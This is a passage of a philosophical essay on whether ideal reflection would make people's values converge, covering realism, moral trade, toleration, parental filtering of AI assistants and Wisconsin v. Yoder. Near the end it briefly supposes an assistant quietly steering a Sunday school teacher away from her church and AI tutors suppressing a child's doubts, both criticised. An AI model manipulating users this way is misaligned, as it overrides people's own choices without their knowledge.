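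We often have no agreed standard for values that could take the place of the fact-checker. Singer would call it progress when students come to oppose factory farming. A student who thinks that animals exist for human use would call it indoctrination, and the receipts don't show who is right. Schwitzgebel and colleagues note that most philosophers who write about the subject think typical North Americans should eat less factory-farmed meat. This is some evidence that the students' views improved, but only if philosophers are reliable on moral questions, and the trolley experiments give some reason to doubt that they are.

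We can still sometimes criticize the way a moral view changed. If a person's verdict depends on which of two cases they saw first, at least one of the verdicts had a cause that the person would probably disown. If a student signs a pledge because a friend stood up, the argument probably had little influence. These checks can show that someone reached a new opinion in a bad way, but not which opinion is right. We can also assess people who don't change their minds, since someone who keeps a true belief after talking with a persuasive liar has done better than someone who gives it up.

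### From minutes to ideal reflection

All these experiments fall far short of ideal reflection. The AI in the conspiracy experiments supplied good information on one subject for about eight minutes. Participants in Dallas had several days for five subjects, each of which a person could study for years. To use these results as evidence about ideal reflection, we have to guess how the effects would grow with more time to reflect.

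If one conversation weakens a man's belief in a conspiracy theory, and the belief then changes little for two months, we still don't know whether he would give up the theory after ideal reflection. Suppose he rates his belief at 80 out of 100, and the conversation lowers it by 20 per cent, to 64. If every later conversation removed another 20 per cent of what was left, ten conversations would bring it down to about 9, which would suggest that he would give up the theory. But the first conversation may have used the best evidence, or persuaded him only of what he already half suspected. His belief might then stay near 64 however long he went on talking, which would suggest that he would keep it.

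Short experiments could also miss slow changes. A woman who leaves a church may spend years reading, arguing and making new friends before she stops believing, and a questionnaire after eight minutes might have recorded no change. On the other hand, the experiments may exaggerate the effect of reflection, because participants risk little by revising a rating in private.

A closer test would give people months with an honest assistant, vary the order in which they met the arguments, and include volunteers from several religions as well as people with none. It would still leave out everyone who declined to volunteer. If the volunteers' views ended up closer together regardless of the order, the optimists would have their first direct evidence of convergence. If their final views instead depended on which arguments they met in the first few weeks, Carlsmith's worry about the choice of process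 would apply to real people.

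## Whether disagreement after full reflection shows that no one is mistaken

Suppose someone ran that longer experiment until its volunteers had reflected ideally, and two parents from the pastor's congregation still disagreed. One sends her children to an outside school, while the other keeps his at home because shared worship matters most to him. Nobody can find a fact that either parent missed or a faulty step in either's reasoning. Whether it follows that neither is mistaken depends on what they disagree about, and on whether there are moral truths that hold regardless of what anyone thinks.

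If two people still disagree about the age of the Earth after full reflection, at least one of them is mistaken, because the Earth has only one age. The mistaken person need not have reasoned badly. A follower of Philip Gosse, who argued that God created the Earth looking older than it was, can fit every observation into that theory and still be wrong.

The same applies to values if there are objective moral truths, provided the parents' views really conflict. It can't be both wrong and permissible to keep children away from outsiders. But two people can respond differently to the same values without contradicting each other. *Value Realism and Idiosyncrasy* argues that realism, the view that such truths exist, allows this even in matters of taste, and even where people could never reconcile their responses. If both parents think that shared worship and wide learning are great goods, and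 the father cares more about the first, neither has to be mistaken. But if he thinks the mother is wronging her children and she disagrees, one of them must be mistaken.

If there are no objective moral truths, an idealizing subjectivist will say that each parent's view is right relative to that parent, because ideal reflection has already removed the false beliefs and inconsistencies that could have made it wrong. But this conclusion comes from the subjectivist's theory, and the disagreement does little to support it. A realist who thinks some people start from bad premises would also expect some disagreements to last.

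### Caligula and the man who ignores Tuesdays

Philosophers test whether a person unmoved by full reflection must have made a mistake by imagining people whose values are monstrous or bizarre but perfectly consistent. Allan Gibbard's example is an ideally coherent Caligula, who wants other people to suffer as much as possible, knows all the facts and has no conflicting aims. Sharon Street thinks such a person is possible, and that a person's reasons depend on the values they start with. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011) explains that for Street this Caligula would have reason to make people suffer.

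Christine Korsgaard, who develops ideas from Immanuel Kant, would deny that Caligula is coherent. When we choose an aim, she argues, we treat it as worth pursuing because we have chosen it, so we treat our own capacity for rational choice as a source of value. Other people have the same capacity, so consistency requires us to value it in them too. If she is right, Caligula has made a mistake that enough reflection would reveal. Critics answer that something can be a condition of value without being valuable itself, as a fresco needs a wall that might otherwise be worthless. Caligula could also value his own capacity to choose and nobody else's, and it is hard to see what fact or rule of logic he would be getting wrong.

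According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dale Dorsey thinks that an immoralist is socially dysfunctional and undermines our shared understanding of ourselves as social beings, but isn't incoherent. This gives the rest of us grounds to criticize Caligula, but it gives him a reason to change only if he already cares about being a social being.

Derek Parfit gave a less extreme example, a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures as most people do, except that he never cares what will happen to him on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a much milder pain on Wednesday, although he has no false beliefs about Tuesdays. Parfit thought this plainly irrational. Street replied in a 2009 paper, "In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference", that the man seems less irrational once we imagine him in detail.

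*Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference (2009)* describes the two versions she considers. In one, the man's concern returns at midnight, and on Tuesday morning he tries to cancel the agonizing operation he booked for himself. His earlier and later selves work against each other, almost like two people. In the other, a man called Indy has the same attitude all week. On Tuesdays he feels detached from pain, like a Buddhist monk ignoring hot coals. If he were locked in a dungeon without a calendar, he could work out that it was Tuesday because pain had stopped bothering him.

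This Indy may seem sensible only because he hardly suffers on Tuesdays. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* therefore has him choose between intense suffering on Tuesday and moderate suffering on Wednesday. A machine would cause the suffering, and if he chose Tuesday, it would also convince him that day that it was Wednesday, so that his detachment wouldn't protect him. If he chooses Wednesday, he cares about suffering on Tuesdays after all. If he chooses Tuesday, he seems as irrational as Parfit's original man.

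The objection shows that Street made Indy more appealing by making him less eccentric. It doesn't show that an Indy who chose Tuesday would be making a mistake he could recognize, since he knows exactly what the machine will do. *Natural Arbitrariness (2010)* quotes Parfit as saying that a preference is arbitrary when no facts about the options give us a reason for it. Calling Indy's preference arbitrary in that sense already assumes that there are reasons he fails to see.

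Michael Smith tried to avoid this assumption by treating arbitrary distinctions as a fault in how a person's desires fit together, like inconsistency. Indy's desires might then count as faulty, but we would have to say which distinctions are arbitrary. Most parents care more about their own children than about other people's, and few of us think they should stop just to make their desires more uniform.

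### The realist's reply

A realist can admit that Caligula and Indy have made no error in reasoning. Chappell (2012) argues in *Knowing What Matters* that such views have no structural flaw but are wrong about what matters. Someone who thinks pain is good in itself may have consistent beliefs and still be mistaken, because pain is bad.

Street thinks a realist is not entitled to be confident that our moral outlook is the correct one. She argues that countless moral outlooks are consistent, and that the causes of ours, such as evolution and upbringing, did not work by detecting moral truths. If one outlook were objectively correct, believing that we happened to have it would be like believing, without checking, that we had won the New York lottery.

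Chappell answers that tickets in a fair lottery have equal chances because a random mechanism picks the winner. No such mechanism picked the moral truth, so we needn't think pain is as likely to be good as bad. He admits that he is relying on his moral beliefs to defend them, but argues that this kind of circularity is unavoidable elsewhere too. Someone could take every past sunrise as evidence that the sun won't rise tomorrow. We still expect it to rise, even though we couldn't prove that person wrong without relying on our own way of learning from experience.

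He also argues that Street's theory may defeat itself. If moral truths are whatever survives scrutiny from a person's own standpoint, someone whose standpoint endorsed torture ought to torture. Many realists believe such a person still ought not to torture. If their belief also survives scrutiny, Street's theory makes it true, which contradicts the theory. Street could reply that it is true only relative to the realists, but they believe it is true for everyone. She therefore has to show that this belief could not survive scrutiny, and she accepts that she must.

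Parfit was also a realist, but he thought disagreement was more threatening. If many people would reject our moral beliefs even under ideal conditions, he asked, how could we be so special as to see the truth when they can't? He therefore tried to show that people would not disagree deeply under ideal conditions, and argued that consequentialism, contractualism and Kantianism, three major traditions of moral theory, lead to the same conclusions.

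Chappell thinks a realist doesn't need this. When two thermometers give different readings, at least one is faulty, and each owner has a reason to check. Similarly, when two ordinary people disagree, one of them has probably made an error in reasoning. But ideal reasoners already know that they have made no such error, and that they disagree because they started from different assumptions. The mother could have learned this by imagining the father's view, so his existence gives her no new reason to doubt her own.

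Real parents are more like the thermometers, and should treat a thoughtful opponent's disagreement as some evidence that they have missed something. Ideal reasoners can use Chappell's reply to defend their views, but it works as well for the father and Caligula as for the mother. Chappell accepts that no neutral test would show whose starting point is right, and that people with a good one are lucky. If he is right, one of the parents may be mistaken, and neither may ever be able to find out which.

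### The case against expecting agreement

Even if lasting disagreement wouldn't prove much, we might hope that people wouldn't disagree for long. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue against this in their essay for Forethought. They ask whether most people with power would come to an accurate view of what makes the future good and be strongly motivated to act on it. Their argument has seven steps:

1. Futures that are nearly as good as possible are a narrow target. People who agree about most things could therefore still think that each other's ideal future wastes most of what was achievable.
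2. Either there are moral truths independent of what anyone thinks, or there are none.
3. If there are, the correct view would probably strike most people as very strange, even alien.
4. People are unlikely to act on a view that seems alien to them.
5. If there are no such truths, the most a person can aim at is the view they would reach by the process of reflection they prefer.
6. People start with different values and prefer different processes, which leave too many choices open for everyone to reach the same view.
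7. Either way, most people are unlikely to agree on a nearly ideal future and work towards it.

The fourth step has to hold whether internalism or externalism about moral belief is true. Internalists think that believing an act is wrong always gives a person some motive to avoid it. If they are right, people may refuse to learn truths that would require large sacrifices of them, which might be why many of us dislike lectures about giving to charity. Externalists think that a person can hold a moral belief without being moved by it. Then everyone might accept the truth and carry on as before, as many people who believe they ought to give more already do.

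To support the sixth step, Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine two people who both become classical utilitarians, which means they want the greatest balance of pleasure over suffering. The two still have to agree about what pleasure is, which experiences are best, and which kinds of brain or computer produce them most efficiently. Some of the possible experiences may be ones no human has had. Many people already value unattractive experiences, such as hard exercise or sad films, so people might not all choose the experiences that attract them most strongly.

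People also have to decide how much weight to give simplicity and their first convictions, and in the formal model of reflective equilibrium that choice alone could change the result.

The argument works best against the hope for an almost perfect future. The parents might disagree forever about the finest kind of pleasure and still agree that nobody should beat children. Most of the optimists' hopes are more like the agreement about beating children. The third step is also less secure than the sixth. A realist like Chappell, who thinks we already know that pain is bad, has no special reason to expect the rest of morality to be alien.

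One critic of the essay objects to its underlying assumption that if people can find moral truths at all, they find them by reflecting. Some eighteenth-century philosophers, such as Francis Hutcheson, thought that people perceive right and wrong through a moral sense. If they were right, the father might have reflected flawlessly and still lack that sense, and an AI adviser without it could mislead everyone. The pastor's deacon would say that revelation is a better route to moral truth. We could widen ideal reflection to include any experience that might reveal a moral truth, but we would then need to know which experiences reveal moral truths and which merely change people. If reflection isn't the way to find moral truth, disagreement after reflection is little evidence about whether moral truth exists.

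### Drifting apart

People today seem to agree about a good deal, since almost everyone values health, wealth and the freedom to run their own life. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that these things are useful for nearly any purpose, so people with different ultimate aims will want them. Once everyone has plenty of these things, people will have to decide what to use them for, and may agree much less.

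People also agree partly because disagreeing can harm them. The Mormon Church endorsed polygamy until the American government put it under intense pressure. In 1890 its president announced a revelation against plural marriage, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice.

The other reason Moorhouse and MacAskill give is that people have done very little moral reflection so far. Two walkers who leave the same spot in different directions will still be close together after ten metres, but after a hundred miles even a small difference in direction will have taken them far apart.

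In their simple mathematical model of this, each person's view drifts at random across a flat surface. The average distance between two views grows with the square root of time, so a hundred times as much reflection leaves two people ten times as far apart on average. That distance is always √2 times the average distance of either view from its starting point.

The model leaves out anything that might pull people back together. Suppose each step moves a person's view at random, typically by about one unit north or south and one unit east or west. After 100 steps, two people will typically be about 20 units apart, and after 10,000 steps about 200. Now suppose each step also takes both people a tenth of the way back to a shared point. They will typically be about 4.6 units apart after 100 steps and no further apart after 10,000. (These are root-mean-square distances.) The shared point could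 represent a moral truth or something in human nature. But if the father and mother have different points, each will settle around their own. The model shows only what happens if nothing pulls people together, so we can't use it to find out whether anything does.

Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that past moral progress predicts future agreement. Over the past few centuries much of the world has turned against slavery and towards democracy and equal rights for women, and they agree that there has been progress on at least many such issues. But we judge the past by modern values, so it is no surprise that history seems to have moved in the right direction. They compare this to watching a sunset at the beach, where everyone sees the line of light on the water pointing straight at them.

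The causes of the change may not last either. Liberal values may have spread because they suited industrial economies, an advantage they would lose once human labour had no economic value. Or they may have spread because countries wanted to trade without fighting, or because certain countries won wars. Many oppressed groups also won better treatment by protesting, striking and arguing for themselves, which farmed animals can't do. Factory farming did not exist in 1900, but by 2025 it was killing over 70 billion land animals a year.

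It is also uncertain whether societies' values are converging. In the World Values Survey, societies tend to become more secular and value self-expression more as they grow richer. But a 2024 study by Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev found that Western countries and the rest of the world had moved further apart over 40 years on questions such as divorce, homosexuality and obedience in children. Moorhouse and MacAskill mention the study but warn that they haven't checked it, and that such results depend on which values researchers choose to measure.

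### What could pull people together

Many moral disputes are partly disputes about facts. Two people may disagree about legalizing euthanasia only because they expect different consequences, and better evidence could lead them to agree. Moorhouse and MacAskill accept this, and also expect AI to expose mistakes in reasoning that people will recognize once someone points them out. If most disagreements had these causes, ideal reflection would remove most of them. Nobody knows what share do, though the American survey about abortion suggests that many people would keep their view even if the facts turned out differently.

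Shared psychology could also lead people to similar conclusions, since nearly all humans feel pain, love particular people and dislike humiliation. For this reason, one commenter in an online discussion of AI and human values estimated a 70 per cent chance that most people would end up quite close after long reflection. The commenter did not give a higher figure because people might choose very different ways to reflect, and because their basic reactions might vary more than we think, among ordinary people as well as psychopaths.

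In another exchange, a commenter argued that many of our moral intuitions are biases that thoughtful people would discard. Yet he guessed, from broad intuitions and a little history, that the future would be worth 5 to 20 times less to him if other humans did the reflecting, and 20 to 100 times less if an AI that didn't share human values did it. His opponent, who doesn't believe in objective moral truths, saw no reason to expect the many possible ways of reflecting to produce similar conclusions.

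MacAskill once thought that the future, if humanity survives, would on average be less than 1 per cent as good as it could be. The arguments in the essay, including those about trade, raised his estimate to nearly 10 per cent, and after further analysis he settled on 5 to 10 per cent. None of these numbers is based on a measurement, and they are estimates of different things. The 70 per cent is compatible with the low estimates of value, because even views that are quite close may be too far apart to hit a narrow target.

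Some readers told Moorhouse and MacAskill that after reflection they would want other people to get what they want, so disagreement would matter less. Moorhouse and MacAskill replied that people may change too much to count on this, just as a six-year-old who is sure that a classmate will be their best friend forever may be wrong.

Moorhouse and MacAskill think shared human preferences are too weak to bring people to exactly the same view. Something that could also influence aliens or AIs might be more likely to do so. For example, the arguments for the correct view might be much stronger than the arguments for any other, or anyone who has a good experience might be able to tell that it is good, much as a person in agony can tell that agony is bad. Moorhouse and MacAskill see some merit in the second idea but warn against being confident in it.

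### Trading without agreeing

People who never agree can still make bargains that both sides prefer. *Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) describes two colleagues, Rebecca and Christopher, arguing about a gun control bill. Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a charity that opposes it, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to one that supports it. If the charities are equally effective, the donations cancel out. Both colleagues also admire Oxfam, so they agree to send it the $2,000 instead. Each thinks this is better than funding both sides of the campaign, and neither has changed their mind about guns.

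The bargain can work even if both are biased. Suppose each thinks their own side's campaigners are twice as effective as the other's. Rebecca then regards the two original donations as equivalent to $500 for her side, since the opposing $1,000 undoes only half of her own. She should prefer that the $2,000 go to Oxfam if she thinks a dollar given to Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar given to her side. Christopher can reason the same way.

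They have to trust each other, because receipts can show where the money went but not what would have happened otherwise. If Rebecca had never really meant to support the gun charity, Christopher has given up his donation for nothing. Ord thinks this problem is hard to solve except among friends or people of known character. People might also start behaving badly so that others will pay them to stop.

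Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a future in which most people want a pleasant world of a familiar kind, while a minority wants as much happiness as possible throughout the universe. The majority could take the Milky Way and the minority every other galaxy within reach, giving both nearly everything they want. Such a bargain is harder if both groups want as much as possible of everything. Two groups that each want the whole universe to worship a different god have little to offer each other, even though they may look more alike than a believer and an environmentalist.

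The ability to bargain also makes threats possible. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to torture them unless people who do care pay. Suppose people spend 99 per cent of all resources on good things and 1 per cent on carrying out threats. If each unit spent on threats does 100 times as much harm as a unit spent well does good, the total is 99 − 100 = −1, so the world is worse than nothing.

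Ord notes that if there are objective moral truths, a trade could satisfy both sides' moral views and still make the world worse. He thinks this is unlikely to happen often, because people's moral views probably cluster around the truth. That is less reassuring if Moorhouse and MacAskill are right that the truth would seem alien to most of us.

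## Should people who would not change their minds be left alone?

People who still disagree after ideal reflection can bargain with each other, but they can also just leave each other alone. The father in the congregation who weighed everything and still keeps his children at home seems to have a good claim to this treatment. The case for him is the non-interference argument:

1. His view would survive ideal reflection.
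2. A view that would survive ideal reflection is not a mistake by the person's own standards.
3. If a view is not a mistake by a person's own standards, outsiders may not override it for that person's own good.
4. He wrongs no one else by acting on the view.
5. So outsiders should leave him alone.

The conclusion follows if outsiders may interfere with someone only for that person's own good or to prevent a wrong to someone else. But each premise is open to doubt, and the fourth is especially doubtful when a parent makes choices for a child.

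### Knowing that a view would survive

The father has at least examined the case against his view, but we can only guess whether the pastor's or the elder's view would survive reflection. Their confidence is poor evidence that it would, because the American survey about abortion suggested that people on opposite sides can all expect reflection to confirm their views.

An AI might predict the result of reflection better. Researchers could test its predictions on people who later reflected for a long time, but those people would be volunteers, and the pastor might not resemble them. Researchers would also have to specify which process of reflection the AI should predict, since someone might keep a view after some reasonable processes and not others.

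Even a good test of whether people's views would survive reflection would make many mistakes. Suppose 1,000 church leaders refuse to reflect, and 200 of them have views that would survive it. A test that is right about 90 per cent of each group would clear 180 of those 200, along with 80 of the other 800. Nearly a third of the leaders it cleared would have changed their minds if they had reflected. It would also fail 20 leaders whose views would have survived. A government that tolerated only those who passed would need officials to run the test, and those officials would have great power over which religions survived.

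The second premise claims only that a person whose view survives reflection has made no mistake by their own standards, not that the view is right. This is plausible for many values but less so for factual beliefs, because most people's standards include believing what is true. A creationist who wants to know the real age of the Earth has failed by that standard, even if no amount of thought would lead him to see it.

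### Toleration without a test

John Stuart Mill defended a similar conclusion in *On Liberty* (1859) without asking how people had arrived at their views. He held that society may restrain adults to prevent harm to others, but not for their own good. One of his reasons, reported in Berlin's *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1969), was that people who ignore good advice do themselves much less harm than they would suffer if others could force them to do what those others consider good.

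Mill also expected freedom to bring the truth to light and to produce original, independent people. Berlin points out that this claim depends on evidence and is separate from the claim that coercion is bad in itself. James Fitzjames Stephen, a Victorian critic of Mill, argued that love of truth and fierce individualism grow at least as often in severely disciplined communities as in freer ones, and Berlin gives the Calvinists of Scotland and New England as examples. If Stephen was right, we have less reason to value liberty as a means of producing independent people, but we could still object to coercion as bad in itself.

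Mill applied his principle to the Mormons, whose polygamy he strongly disliked. He thought outsiders could send missionaries to argue against it, but shouldn't abolish it by force as long as the Mormons attacked no one and let dissatisfied members leave. He didn't ask whether Mormon beliefs would survive ideal reflection.

Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, imagines asking for the salt at dinner. His daughter, who worries about his health, won't pass it. He tells her that he understands the risks and that it is his body and his life. If she still refuses, she offends against his autonomy, although salt has nothing to do with his deepest commitments. Enoch calls this kind of autonomy sovereignty, meaning that some decisions are a person's own to make. He distinguishes it from non-alienation, a person's ability to live by their deepest commitments.

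Sovereignty protects both the father who has examined his faith and the elder who has never examined hers. So we don't need to know whether adults' views would survive reflection in order to respect their decisions about their own lives. The non-interference argument is stronger without its first two premises, because it then covers more people and doesn't depend on a prediction that nobody can check.

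This protection has limits. Enoch imagines a conscious patient who refuses a life-saving blood transfusion because she believes her religion, Christian Science, forbids it. He thinks doctors have a reason to respect her refusal and a reason to save her, and he doesn't say which is weightier. In a later article, he argues that autonomy makes a life better, other things being equal, and that people are more autonomous the more control they have over their lives. If control is one good among several, a large benefit may sometimes justify a small loss of control, as many people accept with seat belt laws.

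### Acting on a change of mind that never happened

Even if we should leave people alone when their views would survive ideal reflection, it doesn't follow that we may interfere with everyone else. Shlegeris's optimistic acquaintances expect the members of the congregation to change their minds after such reflection. If this expectation is correct, the non-interference argument still doesn't show that others may act on that change now, for example by removing the pastor's content filters.

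Berlin warned that such an inference can lead to coercion. People sometimes distinguish a person's "real" self, which is rational and wise, from the ordinary self, which has foolish wishes. Someone then claims to know what the real self wants and forces the ordinary person to do it in the name of that person's own freedom. Berlin accepted that it is sometimes justifiable to coerce people for the sake of a goal, such as public health, that they would pursue if they were more enlightened. But he rejected the further claim that they had therefore already chosen it, which he called a "monstrous impersonation".

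A government that removes the pastor's filters should admit that it is overruling him, and then it has to show that the benefit justifies doing so. If it claims instead that the pastor's real self wanted the filters gone, it can treat his protests as unimportant. Theories of extrapolated preferences don't have to be misused this way, but they give an official a detailed description of a better self whose wishes can be substituted for the pastor's own.

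Berlin also objected to steering people towards ends that a reformer can see and they can't, even for their own benefit. An assistant would do this if it quietly drew Hannah, the Sunday school teacher, away from her church because an improved Hannah would have left.

Enoch is more sympathetic to the idea that it matters what people would agree to. He admits that hypothetical consent can seem as useless as hypothetical water to a thirsty person. But he describes a case, loosely based on one of Mill's, in which it seems to matter. You are about to step onto an unsafe bridge, and I can't warn you in time because we don't share a language. It seems permissible for me to hold you back, since you would change your plans if you knew the bridge was unsafe.

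That case is easy because you want to get across alive, you lack one simple fact, and you can decide for yourself once an interpreter arrives. The pastor, by contrast, can hear the evidence about filters today. If he learned that they were failing to protect his congregation's faith, he might remove them to serve the aims he already has. But years of ideal reflection might change his aims, and then his improved self would no longer be a guide to his present ones.

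The imagined consent also may not add anything. If the pastor would agree to remove the filters because he would discover that they harm children, that harm seems to be a reason to remove them whether or not he would agree. Enoch replies that consent can matter regardless of why someone gives it. An unconscious patient might want a transfusion because she loves life, fears death or hopes to finish a philosophy paper, and her doctor needn't know which. But he suggests that this reply may fail when we ask what people would accept if they were rational, because we may then really be asking what they have good reason to accept. Appeals to ideal reflection face the same difficulty. If we say that the pastor would change his mind because he would understand the reasons better, we should state those reasons.

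Enoch then compares a woman who is a Christian Scientist with a man who is terrified of needles. Both are unconscious, and both would refuse a transfusion if they were awake. Enoch thinks doctors may treat the man, but he finds it more troubling to treat the woman. The difference remains even if full rationality would rid the man of his fear and the woman of her religion. He thinks this is because the woman identifies with her refusal and wants to go on acting on it, while the man may regard his fear as something to overcome.

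If that is right, respect for the pastor depends more on what he is committed to now than on what he would believe if he were perfectly rational. Enoch mentions a harder case, in which an unconscious Christian Scientist would have lost his faith if he had been awake, and isn't sure what to say about it. The pastor resembles that man, but he is conscious and can answer for himself. Enoch thinks that when someone has actually made a decision that was theirs to make, what they would have decided under other conditions doesn't count as consent.

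He also cites the philosopher Japa Pallikkathayil's example of an absent colleague who would gladly lend you a book if you asked, but would resent your taking it without asking. Similarly, being confident that the pastor would agree to remove the filters is a good reason to make the case to him, but it doesn't justify removing them without doing so.

### Offering, requiring and imposing

Outsiders who want the congregation to reflect could do three quite different things:

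| | Example | What outsiders would have to justify |
|---|---|---|
| **Offer reflection** | Any adult can talk privately with an honest assistant and stop at any time. | Very little, if they are honest about where the conversation might lead |
| **Require exposure** | Every adult must spend a week hearing the case against the church's teachings, and can then ignore it. | The use of force, and the choice of what people hear and in what order |
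| **Impose conclusions** | The government forbids the church to teach that the Earth is young. | The claim that being right about a belief entitles them to suppress its rivals |

Mill's missionaries were making an offer. But offers can become harassment, especially if an assistant repeats them every day, so people also need a way to make the offers stop.

Shlegeris finds the prospect of permanent enclaves sad, but he objects to a centrally enforced policy on how people should reflect and update their views, which he considers conceivable but illiberal. He also doubts that AI companies should decide exactly which process of reflection their users go through or how much contact with society they need. I think he is largely right about adults. Whoever designed the compulsory week would influence its results, because the order and wording of moral questions affect even philosophers' answers.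 There is also little reason to expect the week to work, since the experiments on reasons and dialogue are weak evidence about people who are forced to listen.

Shlegeris's objection to mandatory reflection is weaker when leaders choose the filters for other adults. A law could forbid anyone to cut another adult off from honest assistants without dictating how that adult should think. Hannah could then ask an honest assistant about Greenland's ice, while the pastor would remain free not to. One of Shlegeris's critics said he would be surprised if society still allowed people to force others to use only AIs that tell them egregious falsehoods. Shlegeris could accept a ban on that and still oppose mandatory reflection.

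The law would restrict some voluntary arrangements too. A group of adults might agree to share one filter and ask the elders to hold the password, much as a gambler asks a casino to refuse him entry. The law could allow this if each member could withdraw, perhaps after a short delay. An agreement that bound someone for a thousand years would be much harder to defend.

### Children and the open future

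The father has thought carefully about his own life, but his children haven't had the chance to think about theirs. If he wrongs them by keeping outsiders away, the non-interference argument doesn't justify leaving him alone, however well he has reflected.

In 1980 the philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that children have a right to an open future. Millum sets out the argument in *The Foundation of the Child's Right to an Open Future* before criticizing it. Feinberg noticed that young children can't yet use some of the rights adults have, such as the right to choose a religion, but that other people can violate those rights in advance. A two-month-old baby can't walk down the pavement, but someone who cut off her legs would violate her future right to do so. Feinberg called these "rights-in-trust". In places he wrote that education should give a child as many opportunities as possible.

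The homeschoolers' filters look like a case of this. An adult has a right to decide what to believe about God. If her parents made sure she never met a serious alternative to their faith, they may have made that decision for her.

Millum thinks the comparison with cutting off a baby's legs is misleading. That is an assault on the child she is now, and it destroys a capacity, whereas parents who limit her opportunities may leave all her capacities intact. The right to own property doesn't entitle anyone to a particular house. Respect for autonomy doesn't support a right to an open future either, because it means respecting what autonomous people decide now. If a man lends you his pen today, it doesn't matter that he would refuse tomorrow. A small child isn't autonomous yet, so her parents have no autonomous decision of hers to respect.

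Trying to keep every option open would also have absurd results. Millum imagines a popular sect that admits only people baptized as infants. Graeme declines its offer to baptize his baby daughter, so she can never join. Shamina takes a job in another city, where her son's new school has no music lessons and teaches one fewer language. Both parents have closed off options for their children, but it seems implausible that either has violated their child's rights.

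A right to a reasonable range of options avoids these results, and most philosophers who cite Feinberg have something like it in mind. But applying it requires deciding which options matter, and Feinberg's argument gives us no way to do that. In a later article, *No right to an open future*, Millum concludes that there is no compelling argument for a distinct right of this kind. He thinks we can base the justified claims made in its name on the child's interests or on other uncontroversial rights.

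*Liberalism, Neutrality, and the Child's Right to an Open Future* (2020) argues that a state that tries to maximize children's options is not neutral between traditional religious communities and the wider society. The wider society offers young adults many more options than a traditional community does, but not all the options the community offers. For example, a child who grows up in a suburb may never be able to live an Amish life the way someone raised Amish can.

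Some philosophers would restrict parents much more than Feinberg did. Matthew Clayton, for example, argues that parents shouldn't bring children up as members of any religion, and should leave them to choose when they are old enough. Feinberg expected parents to pass on their values by example and teaching. Millum likewise argues that the right to autonomy can't forbid parents to influence a child's preferences, since it doesn't forbid people to influence an adult's.

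Millum accepts that children have a right to develop the capacity to make their own decisions, and thinks few philosophers would deny it. Parents who brainwashed a daughter until she couldn't think for herself would wrong her by damaging that capacity. This minimal right resolves few questions about ordinary homeschooling. It may matter much more in the future Shlegeris describes, where an assistant could read every message a girl sends, detect her first doubt and reply with a lesson designed to remove it. She might excel at calculus but never learn to question anything she cares about.

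We can't be sure that she would turn out this way, because nobody has raised a child like that. Stephen's point about strict communities gives some reason for hope, though the Calvinists couldn't monitor every conversation. Parents in Shlegeris's future would also have good reasons to filter some of what their children see, since the outside world would be full of addictive media and skilled manipulators. So a law that forced them to give a ten-year-old an unfiltered connection would be a poor way to protect her ability to think.

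Mill suggested a better model, in which the state would examine all children to make sure their parents were educating them. On disputed subjects such as religion, it would test only whether they knew who held which opinions and on what grounds. A homeschooled girl could pass by explaining how geologists date rocks, even if she added that she believes they are wrong. Such compulsory exposure to other views is hard to justify for adults, but easier for children, because someone else is already choosing what they hear.

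### Three Amish teenagers

American judges considered a milder conflict of this kind in 1972. According to Middle Tennessee State University's *Wisconsin v. Yoder (1972)*, three Amish and Amish Mennonite families in Wisconsin took their children, aged 14 and 15, out of school after the eighth grade, although state law required attendance until 16. A county court convicted the fathers and fined them $5 each. The families believed that high school would threaten a way of life based on Paul's instruction to Christians not to conform to the world.

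The United States Supreme Court sided with the parents by six votes to one. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that the state's interest in universal education, however strong, was not absolute. Justice William Douglas dissented in part, because the other justices had weighed only the interests of the parents and the state. He thought the children had constitutional interests of their own and that their wishes should count. Justice Potter Stewart replied that there was no evidence in the record that the children's religious beliefs differed from their parents' (Morgan, 1986, *Wisconsin v. Yoder 406 U.S. 205 (1972)*).

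Frieda had testified that she shared her parents' objection to high school, but the other two had not testified, so the lack of evidence that they disagreed showed little.

Asking them might not have settled the matter either. Bandman (2001), in *A Friendly Critique of a Child's Right to an Open Future*, describes Martin, a 14-year-old who needed surgery for a cleft palate and harelip. His father believed in mental healing and refused the operation. Martin agreed with him and remained disfigured. Someone who has heard only one side since birth may repeat it sincerely, and we can't easily tell how much of the opinion is his own.

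Bandman was puzzled that Feinberg accepted the Court's decision, because Feinberg had warned that an education fit for only one way of life would irrevocably close off others, and that an Amish farmer would struggle to become an engineer or a physician. But Feinberg agreed with Justice Byron White that two more years of school would make relatively little difference to the children and might determine whether the Amish community survived. Bandman replied that pupils who leave school at 14 may never go back. He would replace the right to an open future with rights to develop, which include care and enlightenment as well as freedom.

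Bandman also suggests that Barbara and her parents might later thank someone who had insisted on the extra schooling. But if Barbara had stayed on the farm, she might have thanked her parents instead, so we can't choose between the two upbringings by predicting gratitude.

The decision supports the pastor's filters less than it first seems to. The three teenagers had finished eight grades of public school. White said the case would have been different if the parents' religion had forbidden their children to attend any school or to meet any of the state's educational standards. The pastor could meet many standards with a superb AI tutor and still hide from his pupils for eighteen years that anyone disagrees with him. That goes far beyond missing the two years of school that White thought unimportant.

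### Members who want to leave

Adults in the congregation may also disagree with its leaders. Berlin observes that freedom from interference depends on how much of your life is controlled, not on who controls it, so even a despot could leave his subjects a good deal of freedom. By the same reasoning, a church may allow its members very little freedom even if the state doesn't interfere with it at all.

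The political theorist Chandran Kukathas argued in "Are There Any Cultural Rights?" (1992) that outsiders should tolerate even illiberal communities, as long as members are free to leave. In his view, leaders have authority only while members go along with it. The freedom to leave means little, however, unless a wider society is willing to take people in. Kukathas accepts that members may lose a great deal by leaving, but he thinks they can still be free to do so.

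Susan Moller Okin replied in 2002 that women often lack the freedom to leave in practice. In many traditional communities, girls get less schooling, marry young and learn from childhood to put obedience before their own wishes, so the people with the most reason to leave may be the least able to. Because a woman has to be able to imagine another life before she can choose it, Okin's objection is hard to answer if we treat the right to leave as a substitute for all other protection.

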